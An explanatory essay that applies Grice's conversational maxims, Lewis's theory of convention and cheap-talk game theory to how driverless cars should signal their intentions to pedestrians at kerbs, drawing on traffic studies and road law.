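# When a driverless car should tell pedestrians what it is about to do: Grice's maxims as rules for signalling

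## What Grice's maxims say and how a car can tell a pedestrian anything

In a driverless car, software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras, radar and other sensors. Companies including Waymo, Zoox and Baidu run these cars on public streets. Pedestrians meet them at crossings, in car parks and at kerbs, and each time somebody has to go first. A pedestrian who is unsure what a human driver will do can look at the driver's face or watch for a wave, but a driverless car has no driver to look at, and the pedestrian cannot ask it a question. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which lamp lights up, when, and what it means.

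Engineers have mostly treated signalling to pedestrians as a problem of display design. Philosophers of language have an older, more general version of the problem, which is how much one party should tell another when they have to coordinate, and what the other will infer from being told that much. The best-known answer comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). He thought that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and that this expectation can be divided into a few rules, which he called maxims. Applying the maxims to a car's signals gives predictions that experiments can test.

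### The cooperative principle and the four maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is not normally a string of disconnected remarks. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction, which rules out some of the things a person might say at each stage. Grice's cooperative principle is that a contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under this principle he set four headings, whose names he borrowed from Kant.

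- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to make the contribution true. Do not say what you believe is false, and do not say things without adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice did not give the maxims equal weight. He remarked that people are criticised less for being long-winded than for saying something they believe is false, and he considered taking truthfulness off the list because the other maxims seem to operate only once a speaker has satisfied it. He also had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But he answered that it can also raise side issues and mislead hearers who suppose it must have some point. Similarly, if a car's lamp lights up for no reason, a pedestrian may assume it means something.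 Grice admitted that his two-word maxim on relevance hid questions he found "exceedingly difficult", such as how relevance shifts during an exchange.

### Working out what a speaker did not say

Grice proposed the maxims to explain implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the audience infers by assuming that the speaker is following the maxims. In one of his examples, A is standing beside a car that obviously will not move when B walks up. A says that he is out of petrol, and B answers that there is a garage round the corner.

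B has not said that the garage is open, or that it has petrol to sell. A can get there like this:

1. B has told me that there is a garage round the corner.
2. I have no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating, so I take the remark to bear on my being out of petrol.
3. It bears on that only if B thinks the garage is open, or may be, and has petrol.
4. B knows that I can see this, and has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
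5. So B intends me to think that I can get petrol there, or is at least willing to let me think so. That is the implicature.

People rarely go through these steps consciously. Grice required only that the hearer be able to work the implicature out, and if an argument could not replace the intuition, he did not count the result as a conversational implicature. The hearer needs the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and some background knowledge, and both parties must assume they share all of it. A pedestrian who has never seen a band of cyan light on a bumper does not know its conventional meaning, and so cannot begin the reasoning. B can also cancel the implicature by adding that the garage is probably shut, but a car cannot easily add such a qualification with a lamp.

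Hearers also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. *Grice's maxims*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, gives the example "Mary has 4 cats". The sentence would still be true if she had five, but people take it to mean exactly four, because a cooperative speaker who knew of a fifth cat would have mentioned it. Once a car has a signal for giving way, pedestrians may likewise take an unlit signal to mean that the car will not give way.

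Grice distinguished four ways a speaker can fail to follow a maxim. He may violate it quietly, in which case he is liable to mislead. He may opt out by making it plain that he will not cooperate ("my lips are sealed"). He may face a clash between maxims, as when he cannot be informative enough without going beyond his evidence. Or he may flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for an implied meaning. In Grice's example, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy post by praising only his English and his attendance at tutorials, and the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

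A car can easily follow or violate the maxims. If its panel reads "Stopping" and it then drives on, it quietly violates quality and misleads the pedestrian. Clashes between maxims should also be common, because the software may predict a stop without being certain, and the most helpful sign is then the one it has the least evidence for. Opting out is harder because it has to be visible. A person can say that he would rather not answer, but a dark panel looks the same whether the car has nothing to signal or the panel is broken. Cars seem unable to flout a maxim, because flouting depends on an audience that assumes the speaker knows better, and a pedestrian who sees "Walk" lit up on a car at full speed will suspect a fault long before irony. *Conversational Concurrency* (2024), which applies the maxims to messages between software components, also sets aside deliberate violations and focuses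 on accidental ones.

### Four screws

Grice's own account partly supports applying rules of conversation to lamps and brakes. He wanted to treat talking as one variety of purposive, rational behaviour, and he noted that at least some of the expectations behind the maxims have counterparts in dealings that involve no talk. He gave one counterpart for each heading.

Grice's example for quantity is mending a car. He expects a helper to contribute neither more nor less than the job requires, so if he needs four screws at a particular stage, he expects to be handed "four, rather than two or six". For quality, a person who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt, and a person who needs a spoon does not expect a trick one made of rubber. For relation, someone mixing ingredients for a cake does not want to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later.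 Grice gives no example for manner, and says only that he expects a partner to make clear what he is contributing and to do it reasonably fast.

That last expectation suits a car at a kerb, which should make it obvious when it is giving way and not dawdle. There is some evidence for this: *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review, reports that vehicles which approached pedestrians slowly while yielding could make the yielding harder to understand. Grice also conceded that he had written the maxims as if talk existed only to exchange information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover influencing or directing what other people do, which is roughly what a car does when it gets a pedestrian to cross or wait. It is harder to say whether the car and the pedestrian share a purpose, as a mechanic and a helper do.

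### Evidence and messages

A slowing car and a wet road both give a pedestrian information, but the maxim of quality doesn't apply to a wet road. Grice had drawn the relevant distinction almost twenty years earlier. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) compares "Those spots mean measles" with the remark that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full. Grice called the first natural meaning and the second non-natural meaning. If the spots meant measles, the patient had measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake. Somebody also meant something by the rings, or at least should have, which is not true of the spots.

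Grice's rough formula for non-natural meaning is that a person means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He arrived at it by considering cases that fall short of meaning. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything, so wanting to make someone believe something is not enough. Being open about that aim is not enough either. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would raise Mr X's suspicions even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing has its effect only if he realises that somebody is trying to inform him and is not just doodling.

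In one sentence of the paper, Grice pairs "a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way" with one who stops it by waving. He adds no comment, but the examples just before it show how the two differ. Throwing a banknote out of the window to get a miser out of the room means nothing in the non-natural sense, because the miser need not recognise the purpose, while pointing to the door does mean something. Similarly, the policeman standing in the road would stop even a driver who had no idea what he wanted, whereas the wave works only if the driver recognises it as an order.

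The same contrast applies to cars. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h is evidence that a car will stop, whether or not anybody planned for the pedestrian to notice. A panel that reads "Stopping" isn't tied to the brakes in this way, and a faulty one could light up at full speed. It informs pedestrians only if they recognise it as a message and trust whoever is behind it. Identifying who that is can be difficult, as Grice found with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by the change. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". For a driverless car, these are presumably the intentions of the designers, who formed them long before the car met the pedestrian.

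The maxim of quality therefore applies fully to the panel and hardly at all to ordinary braking. Braking can still mislead people, because they can misread evidence. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, showed 30 people short stretches of a virtual car's approach and asked whether it was stopping for them or passing. When the car approached at a steady 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% judged at the beginning that it was giving way. In Grice's terms, the low speed did not mean that the car would stop, but these participants took it as a sign that it would.

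The distinction is also less clear when engineers design the braking to be noticed. Early braking is mostly like the photograph, since a slowing car persuades even an onlooker who isn't thinking about anyone's intentions. Stopping several metres further back than necessary, with nothing in the way, is more like a deliberate frown, which Grice allowed to have non-natural meaning. An onlooker can make sense of such a stop only as a gesture. So a motion cue can carry a message, although it usually works without one.

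### What a car has to signal with

Traffic researchers draw a similar line, but their test is how a behaviour affects the vehicle, whereas Grice's is how the audience comes to believe something. Tian and colleagues, following the framework in *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), define an explicit signal as behaviour that informs other road users without affecting the signaller's own movement or perception. An implicit signal affects the signaller's movement, and other people can also read it as a cue to what comes next. For cars, the two tests nearly always agree.

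Motion cues, such as slowing, stopping short and edging forward, are the implicit signals. According to *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), these cues remain pedestrians' primary source of information in today's traffic. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that pedestrians rely more on a car's distance than on the time it will take to arrive. If two cars are both four seconds away, the faster one is farther away, so more people will cross in front of it.

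Every car also has explicit signals, such as indicators, headlamps and a horn. According to the same review, pedestrians understood flashing headlamps as a sign of yielding better than they understood a new kind of light band. Brake lights show that a car is slowing, but they face backwards, so a person standing ahead of the car cannot see them. Eisele and Petzoldt, in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*, investigated putting a brake light on the front by showing people videos of approaching cars as seen from the kerb.

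A front brake light is a simple example of an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is equipment on the outside of an automated vehicle that gives explicit signals. Proposals multiplied so quickly that Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020), in *Taming the eHMI jungle*, needed 18 dimensions to classify 70 of them. Tran and colleagues later reviewed 620 publications and counted the kinds of device. Lights were the most common (163), mostly bands, strips and lamps that change colour or pulse, followed by displays with text or icons (153). Another 47 involved human-like features, such as the eyes that Jaguar tried or the smile on a concept car by the Swedish firm Semcon. Sound accounted for 44 and projection onto the road for 37, including a Mercedes concept that projects a zebra crossing and an Audi laser that spells out "Stop!". Some designs put the signal somewhere other than the car,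 either on the pedestrian's phone or clothing (27) or on roadside posts and kerbs (15).

Cars in service use much plainer signals. Waymo put a dome of LEDs on the roof in 2020 to help riders find their vehicle, and by 2023 the dome also showed symbols, such as a warning that a pedestrian was crossing. Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on motion cues. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps, which show that the car is driving itself but not what it will do next.

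### A car approaching a kerb

The maxims can be applied to a simple, ordinary encounter. A pedestrian waits at a kerb with no marked crossing as a driverless car approaches at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The car begins to brake 40 m from where it will stop, just short of the pedestrian's path. To stop in that distance, it must decelerate at v²/2d = 13.9²/80, or about 2.4 m/s², which takes about 5.8 s. Such braking is not unusual. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (2026), a test-track study of passenger comfort with 41 participants, used braking rates of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 m/s².

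| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance left to stopping point | Distance left for a car that does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 41 km/h | 27 m | 26 m |
| 2 s | 33 km/h | 17 m | 12 m |
| 3 s | 24 km/h | 9 m | already past |
| 4 s | 15 km/h | 4 m | |
| 5.8 s | 0 km/h | 0 m | |

The pedestrian needs to know whether this car will stop before reaching their path. Unless it does, the gap is too short to use. A lane 4.2 m wide, the width in Tian's simulator, takes about 3 s to cross at 1.4 m/s, and the car arrives in about 3 s if it does not brake. People evidently sense this. Tian and colleagues tested two cases on either side of the example, with a car at 40 km/h from 33 m and a car at 55 km/h from 46 m, both 3 s away. Hardly anyone crossed when the car kept its speed, and almost nobody set off in the early phase even when it was braking.

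But braking is hard to see at first. After one second, the braking car is only about a metre behind where it would otherwise have been. Trommler, Ackermann and Krems, in *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, had 62 people watch videos of approaching cars and press a button when they had decided whether the car was slowing. Viewers were poor at detecting gentle braking (1.5 m/s²) from 40 km/h. The researchers fitted a model in which a viewer gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, "braking" or "not braking". In this condition the evidence drifted towards "not braking", while at 3.5 m/s² it drifted towards "braking". The car in the example brakes at a rate between these two, and from a higher speed.

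A rough estimate of when the stop becomes visible comes from a measure that Tian and colleagues used. The eye can gauge time to contact, τ, from how fast the image of the car grows. For a car at distance D and speed v, braking at rate a, τ is D/v and changes at the rate −1 + aD/v². A car at constant speed scores −1. Anything above −0.5 means that the present braking is enough to stop the car in time. In designing their clips, Tian and colleagues treated values up to −0.36 as showing little or no sign of braking, with the evidence growing clearer from there. If the car in the example halts 2.5 m from the pedestrian, as theirs did, it passes −0.36 about 3 s after braking begins and −0.16 a second later. (This ignores the pedestrian's sideways distance from the car's line, so the times are approximate.)

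A signal is therefore useful mainly in the first three or four seconds, when the software has already planned the stop but the pedestrian cannot yet see that the car will stop. After 5.8 s the car has stopped, and a signal adds almost no information about whether it will. A late signal keeps the pedestrian at the kerb for a few extra seconds. A false one could do much more harm, because someone who steps out after one second is still in the lane at four seconds, with the car moving towards them at 15 km/h.

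Suppose the car and the pedestrian are alone on the road and share the goal of getting the pedestrian across. Taken at face value, the maxims predict the following.

| Maxim | Naive prediction about signalling | At the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Signal when motion leaves out something the pedestrian needs, and otherwise stay dark | A signal during the first three or four seconds of braking, and none once the car has stopped |
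| Quality | Signal only what is true and what the car has evidence for | No "Stopping" sign until the car is committed to stopping |
| Relation | Signal what bears on the decision to cross | That the car will stop, rather than that software is driving it |
| Manner | Use a short signal with one possible reading | One familiar sign, lit early enough to act on |

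## How signalling between strangers on a road differs from conversation

These predictions treat the meeting at the kerb as a very short conversation. Grice's speakers can see whom they are talking to, take turns, ask what a remark meant and correct themselves. A car and a pedestrian can do little of this, but they still have to settle what Markkula and colleagues call a space-sharing conflict. This is a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. They define a road interaction as a situation in which an observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two road users as influenced by such a conflict.

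Markkula and colleagues count an encounter as an interaction only if both parties respond to the conflict between them. If a pedestrian waits while a driver passes without slowing or looking, only the pedestrian has responded, so the encounter does not count. It might count if the driver had noticed the pedestrian and deliberately looked away to show that he would not give way. An onlooker may be unable to tell these cases apart, and driverless cars make this harder because their sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect.

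The definition also requires much less common purpose than Grice had in mind. In his example, a mechanic and a helper both want the car mended. Two road users in a space-sharing conflict presumably both want to avoid a collision, but each may prefer to go first.

### Coordinating without talk

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis analysed how signals can work between parties who want the same outcome. In his best-known example, the sexton of a Boston church watches the British army while Paul Revere waits to warn the countryside. The sexton hangs one lantern if the soldiers come by land and two if they come by sea, and Revere gives the matching warning. The sexton follows a plan that links what he sees to a signal, and Revere follows one that links the signal to an action.

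A lamp on a car can work in the same way. Suppose the car will either stop or not, the lamp is either lit or dark, and the pedestrian either crosses or waits. The designers can choose among four rules: light the lamp when the car will stop, light it when the car will not stop, light it always, or never light it. The pedestrian also has four: cross when it is lit, cross when it is dark, cross always, or never cross. Of the 16 combinations, only two make the pedestrian cross whenever the car stops and wait whenever it does not. In one of them a lit lamp means "stopping", and in the other it means "not stopping". Either would work, but if the designers adopt one and the pedestrian has learned the other, the pedestrian will step out exactly when the car is not going to stop.

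According to Lewis, a convention lasts because people follow it when they expect others to, and they would follow a different one if others did. People can establish a convention by agreement, as the sexton and Revere did, or by precedent. Pedestrians have made no agreement with car manufacturers, so they mostly have to rely on what similar lamps have meant before.

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how strangers manage with few agreed signals. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963) he separated focused interaction, in which people sustain a shared focus of attention, from unfocused interaction, in which they are merely in each other's presence. Markkula and colleagues put traffic close to the boundary, because the shared focus may last only a moment. In *Relations in Public* (1971) Goffman described how people on a pavement avoid bumping into each other. They scan whoever is approaching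 and use posture and gesture to make their intentions easy to read, which he called body gloss. At some point one person finally reveals which way he will go, through an act Goffman called the critical sign. The matter is settled only a little later, when both have given compatible signs and both realise they have.

A car can give the critical sign by braking. A driverless car has more difficulty reaching the settled stage, because pedestrians cannot see whether its software has registered that they understood.

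The psychologist Herbert Clark made this kind of mutual confirmation central to his account of language. In *Using Language* (1996) he treated conversation as a joint action, which requires people to coordinate as two musicians do in a duet. They rely on common ground, the knowledge they share and know they share. Clark and Susan Brennan had argued in 1991 that speakers look for evidence, such as a nod or a sensible reply, that the other person has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. A pedestrian gives similar evidence by stepping off the kerb, but if they have misunderstood, they are already in the road by the time anyone can tell.

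Road users can rely on infrastructure and social norms, so they do not have to work all this out on the spot. Domeyer, Lee and Toyoda (2020), in *Vehicle Automation–Other Road User Communication and Coordination*, recall that poor communication and unsafe encounters between drivers and other road users caused resistance to the first cars in the early 1900s. Society needed new infrastructure, changes to vehicles and new social norms to limit the harm. A zebra crossing is common ground in this sense, since it indicates who should go first before either party signals.

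### Six differences and the maxims they affect

A pedestrian has only seconds to act, which affects how Grice's maxims of manner and quantity apply. Grice thought that saying too much might only waste time, but a pedestrian at a kerb has no time to spare. Even a clear signal takes effort to process. *Interpersonal Communication and Issues for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stanciu, Eby and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment by Ian Walker in which drivers had to judge what cyclists at junctions were about to do. Drivers understood clear arm signals best and stopped unnecessarily far less often when they saw them, but the signals also slowed their reactions and led to more collisions. Stanciu and colleagues conclude that the signaller should start well before the manoeuvre. For a car at a kerb, this favours one familiar sign over a sentence that the pedestrian must read while watching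 the car.

Strangers also lack a shared history. Friends can settle on private meanings and rely on earlier conversations, while road users have only the signals they have both learned. *eHMI: Review and Guidelines for Deployment on Autonomous Vehicles* describes people as usually exchanging non-verbal cues "quickly and unambiguously", but Stanciu and colleagues report several results that point the other way. In a study by Kazumi Renge, drivers with less than 2,000 km of experience were 30% less accurate than experienced drivers at interpreting other drivers' formal signals, and the gap was widest for informal signals such as flashed headlights. Renge and others later showed 22 filmed scenes to drivers in Finland, Germany and Japan. In one, a motorcyclist raised his middle finger after a car cut him off. German and Finnish drivers generally understood this as an aggressive demand to obey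 the rules, while most of the Japanese drivers took it to mean "thank you". The maxim of manner therefore has to include being clear to people who have never driven, or who learned the signals of another country.

Overhearers cause a different problem, which mainly affects relation. In Grice's petrol example, B's remark is for A, and a passer-by who overheard it would have no reason to act on it. Everyone in front of a car can see its lamp, including people for whom the message is false. Even a lone pedestrian may be unsure whether a car is slowing for them. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* put people at a kerb while an approaching automated vehicle either gave way to them or slowed for traffic ahead. Participants crossed more often when the vehicle was yielding to them, so they could partly tell the difference from its motion. They mostly crossed while it was very far away or waited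 until it had nearly stopped. Only flashing headlights, a signal they already knew, produced some crossings in between. The researchers saw a possible danger in this, since a car can flash its lights at somebody else.

A human speaker chooses words after seeing who is there. A car company chooses its messages in advance, perhaps years before the encounter, and can specify only a rule of the kind Lewis described, which links each situation the software recognises to a signal. This makes the maxim of quantity harder to satisfy, because the car cannot invent a new message for an unusual case. Nobody at the company decides to deceive a particular pedestrian, but the designers know that a rule such as "show 'Stopping' when the predicted chance of stopping passes 95%" will produce some false messages. To satisfy the maxim of quality, they therefore need evidence of how often the rule is right over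 many encounters, as well as what the sensors detect in each one.

Rules fixed in advance also contain assumptions about other people. Stanciu and colleagues mention a crash in which an automated car moved out around an obstacle as a bus approached from behind. Its programming relied on the bus driver giving way, and the car and the driver had no way to settle who would go first.

Errors can also do more harm on the road. Somebody who follows B's directions to a closed garage wastes a walk, but a pedestrian who trusts a false "Stopping" sign may be killed. This strengthens Grice's reasons for ranking quality above the other maxims. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes misinterpretation as one of the most common factors behind pedestrian incidents and accidents, but how many crashes better signals would prevent is uncertain. In a large American survey of crash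 causes, a false assumption about what others would do was the critical reason for 4.5% of crashes. Stanciu and colleagues think miscommunication probably explains some of these, but say there is no good way to estimate how many.

The remaining difference is that signals on a road are harder to clarify or correct than speech. A speaker can say slightly too little because the hearer will ask for the rest, but a pedestrian cannot ask what a car's signal meant, so the signal has to give the right amount of information the first time. Correcting a mistake also helps less than in speech, because switching off a mistaken signal does not bring back a pedestrian who has already stepped out.

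### Whether pedestrians can answer

Pedestrians can communicate even though they cannot ask for an explanation. *Mapping Pedestrian-to-Driver Gestures* (2024) points out that most research on signals from automated cars treats them as one-way, although traffic encounters are reciprocal.

The most direct evidence comes from Pipkorn and colleagues (2025), who analysed movement, gaze and waving by drivers and pedestrians in recordings of ordinary driving in the United States. They used a hidden Markov model, which estimates the unobserved stages of an encounter from the behaviour that each stage tends to produce. Lee and Domeyer report in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* that 60% of the encounters included a two-way exchange of cues. The exchange usually came at the beginning, and later only the driver or only the pedestrian was giving cues.

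Two-way exchange between moving road users was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs. Lee and Domeyer infer that the infrastructure changes how much road users need to communicate. Grice's maxim of quantity would predict the same, since a marking that already shows who goes first leaves less for either party to add. The 60% figure includes glances and changes of speed, so it is not the share of encounters in which people wave to each other.

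Two other American studies fit this pattern. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined videos of drivers yielding to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to sort out who should go first, and pedestrians gestured to say thank you. Because every driver in the sample yielded, the videos cannot show whether a gesture makes yielding more likely. *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. The important features at designated crossings included the pedestrian's pauses, the time gap and changes in acceleration, while distance and two-way gaze mattered more elsewhere.

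Experiments suggest that a pedestrian's signals can influence drivers. Stanciu and colleagues cite one in which drivers yielded 12.6% more often to pedestrians who stared at them, and another in which a raised arm increased yielding by 29% compared with no gesture. But a third study tested several gestures, and only one, a bent left arm with the palm towards the driver, significantly increased yielding.

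*A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* cites research at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where 84% of those questioned said they tried to make eye contact with drivers. Another 9% said they stepped into the road, and 4% said they made a hand gesture. These figures are self-reported, and pedestrians who try to make eye contact do not always succeed.

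Pedestrians can use signals to request, accept, refuse and thank. A foot in the road works like the question "Are you going to stop?", and harder braking works like a "yes". Software can take part in this exchange if it detects the foot and the car responds visibly. But pedestrians cannot ask what a signal means, for example whether a flashing lamp was meant for them or for the cyclist behind. Eye contact and smiles are also less useful, because they normally depend on another person's face. A camera may detect a pedestrian's stare, but the pedestrian gets no reply unless the designers have provided one.

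### Signalling rules in traffic law

Several of drivers' existing signalling duties resemble Grice's maxims. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires a driver to give clear and sufficient warning before turning or moving sideways. The indicator must stay on throughout the manoeuvre and go off once it is complete. "Clear" corresponds to manner and "sufficient" to the first half of quantity. The duty to switch the indicator off protects quality, since an indicator still flashing after the turn falsely signals a second one.

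Under the UK's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and nobody should assume that a flash is an invitation to go. This single meaning would satisfy Grice's maxim of manner, but drivers also use flashes in other ways. Stanciu and colleagues list drivers flashing to give way, thank somebody, warn of police ahead, urge another driver to speed up or let a car merge. A pedestrian who steps out after a flash may be following a convention that the Code rejects. A manufacturer that relied on the Code's meaning alone would misjudge how people respond to a flash.

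California's Vehicle Code comes closest to making a signal depend on its audience. A driver who turns or moves sideways must signal if another vehicle may be affected, and must keep signalling for the last 100 feet before a turn. The first condition resembles Grice's maxim of relation and the half of his maxim of quantity that discourages unnecessary information. But it covers only other vehicles, so a lone pedestrian does not trigger it. The distance requirement gives about 2.2 seconds' notice of a turn at a steady 50 km/h, and more if the car is slowing down.

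None of these rules requires drivers to signal that they are about to give way, which is what a pedestrian at the kerb most wants to know. Traffic law mostly deals with this by specifying who has priority.

Drivers do not always obey the signalling rules. Sullivan, Bao and colleagues (2015), in *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving*, found that 108 drivers on ordinary American streets signalled 75% of left turns and 71% of right turns. They were about five times as likely to signal on major and minor surface roads as on local roads, and 1.5 times as likely when a vehicle was in front of them. Age and gender made no detectable difference. Safety+Health's *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving* describes a separate count of about 12,000 turns and lane changes, in which drivers failed to signal about a quarter of the turns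 and nearly half of the lane changes.

The maxim of quantity seems to explain only part of this. If drivers signal when they think somebody needs the information, they should signal less on quiet local roads, and they do. But Stanciu and colleagues report an observational study by Harold Faw in which drivers signalled 88.7% of the time in light traffic, 92% in moderate traffic and only 78.9% in heavy traffic, where the most people could have used the information. Habit and workload probably matter as well.

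Because some drivers turn without signalling, a pedestrian can infer less from an unlit indicator. Suppose that a fifth of the cars reaching a junction turn right, that 71% of those signal, and that the rest of the cars go straight on and never signal. Out of 100 cars, about 6 turn right without a signal and 80 go straight on. A car with its indicator off then has roughly a 7% chance of turning right, down from 20% before the pedestrian looked at the indicator, but still too high for the pedestrian to step out safely without checking the car's motion. An unlit indicator is better evidence on a driverless car that always signals its turns, though pedestrians can benefit fully only if they can tell that car apart from the others around it.

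### Which inferences need a speaker

A pedestrian can understand many of these signals without thinking about intentions. Someone who has repeatedly seen cars turn left after the left indicator flashes can learn the connection, and Lewis's two plans would then fit together even if the pedestrian had no idea who designed the lamp. Lewis argued that conventional signals also have non-natural meaning in Grice's sense, and the people who established the convention may well have had the necessary intentions, but a pedestrian doesn't need to work these out at every junction. Braking requires even less, since the pedestrian can judge it as physical evidence.

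Reasoning about a speaker becomes useful when the convention leaves something open. An indicator shows which way a driver will turn, but not which of several side roads he will take. Work Truck, a trade magazine, advises drivers not to signal until they have passed any earlier turning, because someone waiting to pull out there may think the car is about to turn into it. In Grice's terms, the waiting driver assumes that the signal is relevant to his side road and that a cooperative driver would not have given it too soon. The signal is true because the car will turn in the direction indicated, but the waiting driver wrongly infers where it will turn.

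Markkula and colleagues note that waving somebody across is a request, but it can always be taken to signal as well that the person waving will go second. The pedestrian infers this promise to wait because it would make no sense to invite someone into the road and then drive at them. If a car displays "Walk", people will probably draw the same conclusion, whether or not its designers meant the sign to commit the car to waiting.

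Pedestrians need both convention and inference to interpret flashed headlights. They know from experience what a flash can mean, but must work out from the situation which meaning applies. A pedestrian might reason that a driver who flashes while slowing is giving way, whereas one who flashes at full speed is warning them to stay back. They can suppose that a human driver has seen them and chosen to flash now for a reason, but with a driverless car they must suppose that its designers anticipated somebody standing there and wrote a sensible rule for the case. This second assumption is a much weaker basis for working out whom the light is for, especially when the car could equally be slowing for traffic ahead.

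## When the car and the pedestrian want different things

The designers who write that rule work for a company whose customer is inside the car. The passenger wants to arrive on time, while the pedestrian wants to cross without waiting for a gap. Neither wants a crash, but each would rather go first, so they have only part of the common purpose that Grice's cooperative principle assumes. (Cars have no wishes. In this section "the car" stands for the passenger and the company whose interests its software serves.)

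### The crossing as a game

Suppose the pedestrian can cross or wait, the car can yield or keep going, and neither can signal. The payoffs below are invented, and the pedestrian's is listed first. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. If both wait, both get 0. In a collision, the pedestrian gets -100 and the car gets -20, because the pedestrian is the one who gets hurt.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
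|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 2, 1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. This game has two. In the first, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields. If the pedestrian waited instead, their payoff would fall from 2 to 0, and if the car drove on instead, its payoff would fall from 1 to −20. In the second, the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. The pedestrian does better in the first and the car does better in the second. The game is close to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. But two drivers who both swerve get a tolerable draw, whereas a pedestrian and a car that both wait have to start again.

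Without a signal, the pedestrian has to guess. If the car yields with probability q, crossing is worth 2q − 100(1 − q) on average and waiting is worth 1 − q, so crossing is better only if q is above 101/103, or about 98%. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The car yields 98% of the time and the pedestrian crosses 9% of the time, so both wait in about 90% of encounters and they collide in roughly one in 590. Each side averages less than 0.1, which is worse than going second every time. This is a reasonable picture of two strangers who don't know which of them will go first, although real people don't choose at random.

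When the car sends a truthful message and the pedestrian believes it, both do better than they would by guessing, even though they still disagree about who should go first. If the car signals that it will yield, the pedestrian crosses, and yielding is then the car's best choice. If it signals that it will keep going, the pedestrian waits, and the car does best by driving on.

The maxim of quality requires a car's signals to be truthful, but it does not determine who should go first when the car and a pedestrian both want to. A car could signal at every crossing that it will not stop, and then not stop. Its signals would be truthful, and it would always go first. Something else, such as a zebra crossing or a traffic law, has to determine who has priority.

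The car can gain by lying when it would stop if it had to. Suppose its software brakes for anyone who steps out, but it displays "Not stopping" to keep people on the kerb. A pedestrian who believes the sign waits, and the car gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Once pedestrians learn that the sign is a bluff, they will ignore it, even when the car cannot stop.

### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds the sender to nothing. A lamp on a bumper comes close to this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides' interests only partly coincide. In their model, a sender knows something that the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. They proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports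 only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in one of the proofs and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

Their standard example, with quadratic losses, can be adapted to a road. Suppose a car's software knows how long a pedestrian should wait before crossing, and that every value from 0 to 10 seconds is equally likely. The pedestrian wants to wait exactly that long, but the car would like them to wait slightly longer. Suppose also that each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual wait and the one it wanted. (On a real road, stepping out too early is much worse than stepping out too late.)

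| Extra wait the car wants | The most that its messages can distinguish |
|---|---|
| None | The exact time |
| 0.5 s | 0–1.3 s, 1.3–4.7 s or 4.7–10 s |
| 1 s | 0–3 s or 3–10 s |
| 2.5 s or more | Nothing |

In the third row, a pedestrian who hears "0–3" waits 1.5 s, and one who hears "3–10" waits 6.5 s. If the true figure is 3 s, the car's preferred wait is 4 s, which is equally far from both, so the two messages suit it equally well. Below 3 s it does better with "0–3" and above 3 s with "3–10", so it reports the range honestly. It could not credibly report anything finer, because it would always have an incentive to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that signalling is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

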